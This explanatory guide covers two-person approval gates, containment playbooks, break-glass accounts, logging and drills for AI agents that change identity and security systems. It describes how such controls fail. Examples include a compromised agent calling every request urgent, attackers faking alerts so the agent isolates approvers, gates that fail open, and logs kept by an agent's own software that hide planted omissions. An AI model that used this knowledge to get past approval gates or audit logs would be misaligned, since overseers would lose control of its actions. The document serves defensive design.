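Some waits are much longer than average. With two named approvers, the chance of waiting more than an hour is 1 − (1 − e⁻³)², or about 10 percent. Adding the 15 minutes of reading suggested earlier for a serious change brings the average to 45 minutes for two named approvers and 24 minutes for the fastest two of five. A company that measures only the time to a vote might see 9 minutes as a good result when the two quickest people were approving without reading.

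Replacing an approver who has been silent for half an hour helps, because that person is probably in a meeting or asleep. The formula shows no benefit from a one-for-one replacement because it assumes exponential response times, and real response times aren't exponential. Absences aren't independent either. If the paging service fails 5 percent of the time, no pool of approvers, however large, can be reachable more than 95 percent of the time.

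Letting anyone in a large pool approve a change also removes the protection of drawing approvers at random. A thief who has stolen two of the five accounts can approve a change immediately, but a random draw would pick those two only one time in 10. A reasonable compromise is to draw a random pair for ordinary changes and notify the whole pool only for urgent requests to remove access. The gate should treat a request as urgent only if the security software has raised an alert, because a compromised agent would describe every request as urgent.

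### Nights, weekends and small teams

An office that is open 40 hours a week is closed for the other 128, or 76 percent of the week. Darktrace, which sells software that responds to attacks automatically, cites an older Mandiant analysis in which more than half of ransomware compromises happened outside working hours. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an illustrative attack in which detection software spots the intruder over a weekend but gives the alerts the wrong severity, so nobody on call receives a page.

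If people asleep at home are reachable half the time, two named approvers will both answer on one night in four. A pool of nine would be needed to make two approvers as likely to be available at night as they are with a pool of three during the day. Paying three people to be on call is cheaper. If each is reachable 95 percent of the time, at least two will be available 99.3 percent of the time. With nine people in the rota, each is on call one week in three, which many staff would find tiring but tolerable.

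A company with three administrators can't do this, because all of them would be on call every night. It could train a director as a business approver, or pay an outside security provider to supply the technical one. Attackers could then try to get in through the provider's staff, so the staff should be able to approve requests but not file them. Otherwise, the company can leave most changes until morning. Adding an administrator or a detection exclusion can nearly always wait, and a tired approver might miss an attacker's request at 3 a.m.

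What can't wait is stopping an attack, and waking two people to approve every step is a poor way to do that.

### Containment approved in advance

Two people can approve in advance a playbook that lets the agent take a narrow set of containment actions, such as ending an account's sessions or isolating a laptop. The playbook states when the agent may use these actions and how far it may go. When the conditions are met, the agent acts at once and a human reviews the action afterwards.

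Approving a playbook is an exception to single-use approval, because one decision covers many future actions. The playbook's limits therefore have to replace the approvers' review of each action. The approvers should sign the playbook's exact text, and the executor should keep a copy and enforce the limits itself.

Security Boulevard recommends starting with reversible actions, such as ending a session, isolating one computer or briefly blocking one internet address. It would still require human approval before an agent disables privileged accounts that production systems use, replaces the keys of important programs or ends everyone's sessions. It also recommends limits on scope, hourly rate and duration.

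| Part of the playbook | Limit |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Okta or the EDR software reports, with high confidence, that someone has stolen a session |
| Permitted actions | End one account's sessions; isolate the laptop it was using |
| Permitted targets | Employees' accounts and laptops; no servers, program accounts or emergency accounts |
| Number | Three accounts and three laptops an hour, counting all agents together |
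| Approvers | At least three must still be able to approve after the action |
| Duration | Isolation ends after one hour, or at 9:00 if it began at night, unless a person extends it |
| Notice | The gate pages the on-call analyst immediately |
| Review | A person reviews each use by the end of the next working day |
| Expiry | The playbook stops working after 90 days unless two people approve it again |

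The limit on approvers exists because an attacker could fake signs of a stolen session on one approver's account after another, and so get the agent to isolate the people who would have stopped the next change.

A short isolation limits the damage if the agent is wrong, but an intruder can wait for it to end. The longer limit makes sense at night because the laptop's owner isn't using it and the analyst may take a while to investigate. The analyst should get a second page before the isolation ends.

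After a wrong containment of this size, someone has to sign in again and loses up to an hour's use of a laptop, so five mistakes in a month waste only about five working hours. If the agent could end every session in a company of 2,000 people, and each person needed ten minutes to get back to work, one mistake would waste 333 hours. Containing an account that runs a program could do much more harm, so the playbook excludes program accounts. Security Boulevard warns that automatic clean-up can destroy evidence. The agent should therefore isolate the laptop but not wipe or restart it, since a restart clears the memory where investigators may find traces of the attack.

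Suspending an agent also needs to be fast, and Columbus suggests that companies track how quickly they can shut down their own agents. Any administrator should be able to suspend an agent without a second person's approval. At worst, a mistaken suspension usually delays some work, and restarting the agent can wait for a second person to approve it.

### A stolen session, minute by minute

Stealing a session means copying the token a browser holds after sign-in, which lets the thief skip the password and the second factor. Kutscher reports that attackers now harvest session cookies and other long-lived tokens to get past standard defences.

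Suppose malware on the laptop of an Okta administrator at the invented company steals her session. She also belongs to the "cloud-admins" group, so the thief can use the AWS administrator role. The times are invented, but the intrusions described above suggest that the thief is not unusually fast.

| Minute | What the thief does | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens Okta with the stolen session | Nothing yet |
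| 2 | Takes on the AWS administrator role and receives an AWS session valid for one hour | Nothing yet |
| 5 | Loses access to Okta but keeps the AWS session | The agent ends the administrator's Okta sessions, isolates her laptop, pages the analyst and files a request |
| 10 | Finds the key to the EDR console in the secrets store | One approver is reading the request, and the gate waits for a second |
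| 14 | Studies the EDR settings | The second of two approvers opens the request |
| 18 | Excludes a folder on every server | The first approver has approved, and the second is still reading |
| 20 | Loses the AWS role and the EDR key | Both have approved, and the executors make the changes |
| 30 | Would have started copying the customer database | Staff check what the thief did |

The agent isolates the laptop because the administrator will soon try to sign in again, and the malware could steal the new session as well. Ending the Okta sessions doesn't end the AWS session, which AWS issued separately.

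The request is one plan with two parts. The first removes the AWS administrator role from everyone who gets it through Okta, which cuts off all the cloud administrators, including those who would respond to the attack. The second gives every server a stricter EDR policy without exclusions, which may stop legitimate programs, and revokes the key that the thief may have read. Each part scores 3 for reach and 2 for reversibility, so the plan needs two approvers.

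The times come from the earlier averages, and other arrangements would give different results. The agent files the request at minute 5, and the fastest two of five approvers open it 9 minutes later. Reading takes 6 minutes because the plan only removes access and tightens detection.

| Arrangement for the plan | When it runs | What the thief has done by then |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | Minute 5 | Taken on the AWS role |
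| Fastest one of five approvers | Minute 15 | Also found the EDR key |
| Fastest two of five | Minute 20 | Also added the exclusion |
| One named approver | Minute 31 | Also begun copying the database |
| Two named approvers | Minute 41 | Copied the database for 11 minutes |

In a real attack, having no approval gate is best. The response comes 15 minutes sooner than it would if two of five approvers had to agree, and the thief never reaches the EDR key. Waiting for the second approver accounts for 5 of those minutes.

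The approval gate is useful when the alert is wrong. For example, Okta might flag a theft when the administrator had only connected through a new network. The agent would still end her sessions and isolate her laptop at minute 5, but an approver who phoned her would refuse the remaining actions. If nine out of ten such alerts were false, an agent without the gate would cut off the company's cloud administrators and change the policy on every server nine times by mistake for each attack it stopped 15 minutes sooner, and few companies would keep using it.

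If the company had no playbook and required two approvals for everything, the thief would also have kept the Okta session until minute 20. That would probably be the worst delay, because an Okta administrator can reset other people's second factors and add an outside identity provider.

Making the action narrower is the better way to save the 15 minutes. AWS can block one person's session on a role without affecting anyone else's. If the two approvers had put that action in the playbook, with the same limits on number and duration, the agent could also have ended the thief's access to AWS at minute 5, and the drastic plan could have waited until people had read it.

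### When the approval system is down

The gate should fail closed, blocking a change when nobody answers or the approval system isn't working. If it failed open and let changes through, an attacker could make any change by crashing the gate or filing requests while the approvers were asleep.

If the gate fails closed, an outage also blocks the changes that would repair it or stop an attack. Two kinds of action should therefore keep working without the gate. The executors should hold signed copies of the containment playbooks so that the agent can still end a stolen session. They should also carry out removals that the approvers have already agreed to, such as ending m.okafor's membership of "cloud-admins" on the planned date.

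The hardest case is an outage of the identity system. Microsoft distinguishes user lockout, in which people can't reach their applications, from administrator lockout, in which nobody can manage the service. Two-person approval can turn a user lockout into an administrator lockout. Suppose two people approve a new Okta sign-in policy that admits only company laptops, but a mistake in the policy stops Okta from recognizing those laptops, so nobody can sign in. Loosening the policy requires two approvals, but the approvers can't reach the approval page because it also uses Okta for sign-in.

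The company can prevent this by keeping the approval system independent of Okta. The approval page should accept the passkeys approvers have already registered with the executor, without requiring an Okta login. Notices should go to approvers by phone, because they can't open their email either. The executor's credential must not depend on the sign-in policy that the executor may have to repair. Then two people can approve the reversal in the usual way.

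An approval rule can also lock administrators out. Microsoft describes a case in Entra ID in which every Global Administrator and Privileged Role Administrator must activate the role before using it, activation requires approval, and nobody has chosen approvers. Entra ID then defaults to the active holders of those roles as approvers, but none are active, so nobody can approve the first activation. The same thing happens if the company chose approvers but has since deleted all their accounts. Someone removing former employees' accounts could cause this without changing the approval rule.

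### Break-glass accounts

A company keeps break-glass accounts, which are emergency administrator accounts that bypass the usual sign-in and approval, for when every normal route fails. Microsoft recommends at least two for Entra ID, with the Global Administrator role permanently active so that nobody has to approve its use. The accounts should exist only in the cloud and should not depend on the company's own directory or another login service. They should also use a different sign-in method from the other administrators. For example, if the other administrators use a phone app, the emergency accounts should use hardware security keys, which still work when the phone network is down.

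Conditional Access policies that can block sign-in should not apply to these accounts, because a faulty policy may have caused the emergency. This exemption makes the accounts attractive to attackers, so the company has to protect them in other ways. Microsoft advises keeping the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations, using the accounts only from a specially secured workstation and alerting other administrators to every sign-in. After each use, people should check the logs to see whether the emergency was real and whether the person who used the account did only what it required. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days and after a change in the IT team.

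The two-person rule can still apply to the safe that holds the emergency credentials. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for dual-control procedures to secure them. For example, one person might have access to the security key and another to its PIN. At least two people should be able to supply each half, or the company could be locked out when one person is away. No AI agent should have access to the key or the PIN.

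The other systems need emergency accounts too, because an Entra ID account is no help if the fault is in Active Directory, Okta or AWS. Microsoft warns against making emergency access to a company's own servers depend on the cloud, or emergency access to the cloud depend on those servers, because one failure could then disable both.

NIST and Microsoft use similar names for different kinds of account. In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, an "emergency account" is one that staff create during a crisis, and software should remove or disable it after a set time. Microsoft's "emergency access accounts" are permanent. NIST calls permanent accounts of this kind "accounts of last resort" and exempts them from automatic removal. A company that applied NIST's rule for emergency accounts to Microsoft's emergency access accounts would disable the accounts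 it needs to regain access after a lockout.

An agent could make a similar mistake with emergency accounts. It could flag them as unused because nobody had signed in to them for weeks, or as a policy gap because no sign-in policy covers them. Two approvers who didn't know what the accounts were for might accept its proposed fix because it looked sensible. The gate should reject such requests outright and return the reason the accounts are exempt.

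### When safety can't wait for two people

NIST has softened its caution about dual authorization. An older version, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, states that organisations do not require dual authorization when immediate responses are necessary for public and environmental safety. Under the current version, they need only consider the risk in such situations. Neither version makes a general exception for urgent business, so a company whose online shop is down can't cite either one to justify skipping the second approver.

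A hospital might need the exception. If a faulty sign-in policy stops nurses from opening medication records at three in the morning, a 30-minute wait for two administrators could harm a patient. Microsoft advises organisations to create contingency Conditional Access policies that they can switch on during an outage to restore access for critical users. As with containment, two people could approve such a policy in advance, limit it to clinical staff and a few applications, and let the manager on duty switch it on alone for four hours. A person on the wards, never an agent, should decide when to switch it on, because an attacker who could fake an outage would otherwise get the agent to loosen the sign-in rules.

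## Testing, logging and measuring the control

Playbooks, emergency accounts and exclusions all let some changes through without two fresh approvals, so someone, perhaps an auditor or a security manager, has to check that nothing else gets through. It is better to start with the changes themselves than with the approval records, because a change that bypassed the policy gate leaves no approval record.

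### Matching changes to approvals

Active Directory, Okta, AWS and most EDR products can log changes to their own settings. The reviewer collects every change from a given period that should have had two approvals, or that agents may never make, and looks for its approval record. The change and the record match if they contain the same accounts, groups and values, and if two different people approved before the change was made. Comparing only the number of approvals and changes would miss a case where two people approved adding m.okafor to "cloud-admins" but a different account was added.

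Suppose the logs contain 260 such changes in a quarter, and 251 have a matching approval. Each of the other nine is an audit finding until someone explains it.

| Changes | What the reviewer discovers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The directory removed temporary members on the planned date | The original approvals cover them, so the matching script should read end dates |
| 2 | Staff used an emergency account in a drill | The drill's own record should list both changes |
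| 2 | An engineer edited "cloud-admins" by hand | He loses the right to edit the group |
| 1 | An old script added an EDR exclusion with its own key | Staff revoke the key and review the exclusion |
| 1 | The log shows a shared administrator account, and nobody remembers the change | Staff treat it as a possible break-in |

The rule covers only agents, so the engineer didn't break it, but his right to edit the group lets him bypass the approval gate. The reviewer should report unmatched changes one by one, because a match rate of 96.5 percent would look respectable in a summary for managers even though the last change in the table could be an intruder's way of regaining access.

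A recorded approval doesn't prove that the change took place, so approvals without a matching change also need review. Usually the executor refused to run the change because the target had changed since the approval, but an approved removal of a former employee's administrator rights, for example, may have failed without anyone noticing. When Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy gate for agents by crashing, freezing and slowing the services it relied on, 287 of 155,946 requests left a recorded decision although the client never received an answer.

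"Two people approve everything our agents change" is too vague to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says the company should first state which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it and who writes them. One proven exception then contradicts the claim, while supporting it requires evidence that the records cover every action. If the evidence does neither, the claim is undecidable. For example, if a storage failure destroyed a week of approval records, the reviewer can't tell whether that week's changes were approved, and the loss is a separate finding. In Zhao's example, a confirmation that appears only in the agent's own chat window doesn't count as an approval, because the agent's side wrote it.

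### What the log must contain and where it must live

An agent's log can list an action but leave out the details that would make the entry useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data it returned. In an identity system, the equivalent is an entry that reads "group modified" without naming the group or the new member.

Each log entry should include the signed request and its result, the instruction the agent was working on, the agent's permissions at the time, any other agent that passed it the task, and the rule the gate applied. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists similar fields and adds the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools, with sensitive data removed. The log should also include refused, expired and withdrawn requests, because a string of refusals may be the only sign that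 a compromised agent is trying one variation after another.

The log should be kept where neither the agent nor the administrators whose changes it records can edit it. A separate AWS account with a few administrators of its own would work. The gate's records and the target systems' logs should reach that account by different routes, so that one intruder can't alter both. Zhao cites an experiment that planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. Checks on that log found none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software revealed all 28.

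The checks that failed used a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before it. Altering an old entry breaks the chain, but losing the newest entries only shortens it, so it still passes. Shaw demonstrated this by crashing a database set to confirm each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received vanished, and every chain still passed. None vanished with the usual setting, which saves each entry before confirming it. The executor should therefore wait until the approval record is on disk before it makes a change. Waiting limits capacity, but Shaw's system, running on a laptop, still handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, far more than the 400 actions a week in the earlier example. The company can also send the latest entry's number and digest to someone outside the IT department every hour,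 which would reveal missing entries at the end of the chain.

Records can also disappear when several programs write to the same file at the same time. Jing found that this silently lost 9.66 percent of records with two writers, 21.93 percent with four and 31.32 percent with eight. Jing's test of a complete system, described above, had shown complete logs because it ran one action at a time. The losses stopped when the writers took turns and saved each record to disk, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so a separate check has to count them.

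The gate and three executors described earlier would make four writers. With 20 serious changes a week, two would rarely write at the same time, so the company would lose far fewer records than Jing did but might take much longer to notice the losses. It could find a lost approval by looking for changes with no matching approval, but this check would miss lost refusals because a refused request produces no change.

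Some products don't keep their history long enough for a quarterly review. Approvers can look back one month in the AWS approval portal, according to AWS's *View operation history*. AWS's general activity log keeps records for 90 days, a day or two short of most quarters, unless the customer arranges longer storage. Intune shows each change in a request's status for up to 30 days. The company should copy these records to its own log as they appear.

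Testing should also check what the log entries mean. In AWS's sample entry for a rejected request, the event name is "SessionApproved", and only the status fields show the rejection. This may be a documentation error, but a script that matched on the event name could count rejections as approvals.

### Checking the configuration

Each check below involves reviewing the settings and attempting a harmless change, because a setting can be on but not cover the route an agent uses.

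| What should be true | How to check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no standing credential for the protected systems | List every key and login that the agent, its tools and its sub-agents can read, and look up what each permits | Nobody counted a tool's stored key as the agent's |
| Requests from software wait for approval | Make a test change through the console, the programming interface and the command line | The program is on an exclusion list |
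| Changing the approvers takes two people | Try to add a test account to the approver group | One administrator can edit the group in another system |
| Changing the approval policy takes two people | Try to switch off a policy that protects only test objects | One administrator can switch it off alone |
| The approvers are different people | Compare their accounts with personnel records | One administrator has two accounts |
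| Nothing runs without an answer | Stop the gate in a test environment and send a request | The default lets requests through |

The last failure is realistic because the product Shaw tested lets an agent's action run when the gate doesn't respond, unless the customer changes the default.

*Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026), a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, ends each step with a test. For Intune's approval feature, an administrator tries to wipe a test device, and the wipe must wait until someone approves it. Perez also lists every program that can change Intune settings and asks who created it, which business process needs it and whether anyone has replaced its secret in the past 90 days. If nobody can say what a program does, Perez would delete it. The first permission to look for is the one that allows remote wipes. Perez recommends repeating this check every quarter, and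 the reviewer can go through Intune's exclusion list at the same time. Microsoft says Intune's audit log records each exclusion added or removed.

Testing should also cover Intune's recovery procedure. If the approval policy for roles locks administrators out, Microsoft tells them to delete that policy. Changes to approval policies are supposed to need approval themselves, so the tester should confirm that the deletion doesn't take effect until a second person approves it.

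### Drills

The most informative drill is a request that the approvers should refuse. Hsu and colleagues recommend planting harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. One might add a contractor whose contract ended last month to "cloud-admins". Another might exclude a whole drive from scanning when the ticket specifies one folder. Someone outside the approver group writes the request and sends it through the agent's usual channel. The executor blocks every request on its list of tests, even with two valid approvals. As an extra precaution, the contractor request can use a disabled account.

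Approvers should know that the company sometimes tests them with requests they ought to reject, but not when. If both approvers accept a test request, the company should first check what the screen showed them. Approvers who fear punishment for failing a test may start refusing anything unusual.

The software needs its own drills, which testers can run on an empty group that grants no access. They try to get a change through by editing a request after its approval, submitting one approval twice, approving from two accounts that belong to the same person, or using a request after its deadline. Each attempt should fail, and the testers should check the directory to confirm that nothing changed.

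Tests can also stop working. One of Jing's tests was supposed to damage part of the system, but after a software change it silently stopped doing so. This lowered the measured share of cases in which the system failed closed from 87.5 to 81.2 percent, although the system was no worse. A company can test its own matching script by deleting one approval from a copy of the log and checking whether the script reports it missing.

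A simpler drill checks that approvers still answer. AWS added test approvals to its Multi-party approval feature in March 2026 and recommends running them every 90 days. According to AWS's *Baseline an approval team*, administrators can select approvers by when they were last active, and those approvers must respond through the normal approval portal. Teams can fail because people leave or lose interest, or because an administrator chose the wrong approvers or threshold. For other products, the company can send its own test request at an unannounced hour, sometimes at night, and measure how long the second answer takes to arrive.

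In a test like this, the right response is always to approve the request. Approvers who see a harmless request every 90 days and nothing suspicious in between are practising quick approval, so the company should also test them with requests they ought to refuse.

Rehearsing an identity system outage takes more planning, but nobody has to switch Okta off. The approvers sign out of everything and use neither Okta nor email for an hour. During that time, they must receive a notice by phone, approve a harmless change with their passkeys and confirm the result. Meanwhile, two colleagues fetch the emergency credentials from the safes and sign in. Blocking the approval server's connection to Okta makes the rehearsal more realistic, because the software may depend on Okta in a way its owners have forgotten.

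Perez recommends practising at least once a year how to regain access after losing the administrators' workstations. At least one recovery workstation should stay outside Intune so that a mass wipe can't erase it. The emergency credentials should not be in a password manager on a managed laptop, because the same wipe would erase them.

The rehearsal should include a slow system as well as one that is down. In Shaw's experiments, a slow database accounted for 205 of the 287 decisions that the gate recorded but never delivered. Staff who see no answer may resubmit the request or assume it failed, and the rehearsal shows whether they check the target first.

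### What a handful of tests can prove

Suppose that two approvers together miss a share p of bad requests. The chance that they catch all of n independent test requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 tests and a miss rate of 14 percent, that is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. A pair that lets through one bad request in seven therefore has a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. Setting the chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

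1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests, with no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If approvers miss one of 20 planted requests, the upper limit on their true miss rate rises to about 22 percent (one-sided, 95 percent confidence). A company that plants one request a week needs more than a year to reach 59, the number approvers must catch without a miss to show a miss rate below 5 percent at the same confidence.

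Even these limits are optimistic, because tests are rarely independent. Shaw makes the same point about the gate experiments, in which none of the 125,112 decisions that reached a client was missing from the log. The risk was concentrated around faults, and most kinds of fault occurred only five times, so treating each decision as a separate trial would make the upper limit too low. Similarly, 20 requests for expired contractors, all shown to the same two people, mostly test whether those two check contract dates. An attacker would also prepare a request more carefully than a colleague writing a drill.

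Planted requests are much better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out. If both approvers give administrator rights to someone who left the company in October, that single test shows that the control can fail.

### Measures and how they mislead

The gate's log makes it easy to produce monthly figures. Each of the usual ones can look good when the control is failing.

| Measure | Definition | How it misleads |
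|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refused requests as a share of those decided | It is low if the agent's requests are good, and also if nobody reads them |
| Time per review | Time from opening a request to voting | A forgotten browser tab counts as reading |
| Agreement | Share of requests on which the two first votes match | Two people who approve almost everything almost always agree |
| Expiry rate | Share of requests that lapse without a decision | Approvers may let a doubtful request lapse to avoid refusing it |
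| Emergency-access use | Sign-ins to break-glass accounts | Zero may mean that nobody tested the accounts |

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading two of these can be. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Yet the median time from an agent's submission to the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code had probably just waited longer in the queue, but a manager who saw only the longer times might think that reviewers had become more careful. The agents may also have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, although approvals of human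 code in the same projects fell.

Review time should start when the approver opens the request. Very short times are the most useful data, because 20 seconds is not long enough to trace what a group controls.

Yu and colleagues also suggest reviewing long runs of approvals by one person. Such a run is weak evidence by itself, because if 5 percent of requests should be refused, a perfect approver will still approve 40 in a row about 13 percent of the time.

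The rate at which two approvers agree needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Two people who each refuse 5 percent of requests at random, without reading any, will agree on 90.5 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05²). The disagreements are more useful than the agreement rate. If one person approved a request and the other refused it for a good reason, requiring two approvals stopped a change that the first person alone would have let through.

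A rising expiry rate may mean that approvers are overloaded or that a faulty agent is sending them too many requests. AWS's log helps separate these causes because it lists who approved, who rejected and who never took part. AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval* describes a monthly email that totals the requested, answered, expired and cancelled operations. It also says that a team can become unhealthy when one approver has not responded for 90 days.

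If a company has two emergency accounts and tests each at least every 90 days, as Microsoft advises, the log should contain at least eight test sign-ins a year. Fewer means staff skipped tests. Many more sign-ins may mean that approvals take too long and administrators are using the emergency accounts to avoid them.

None of these figures measures whether the approvers were right. To check that, Hsu and colleagues recommend sampling completed reviews and judging their quality. A specialist who took no part in the decisions could re-examine ten approved requests each quarter, looking at the original evidence before reading the approvers' reasons. At 15 minutes per request, this takes two and a half hours per quarter.
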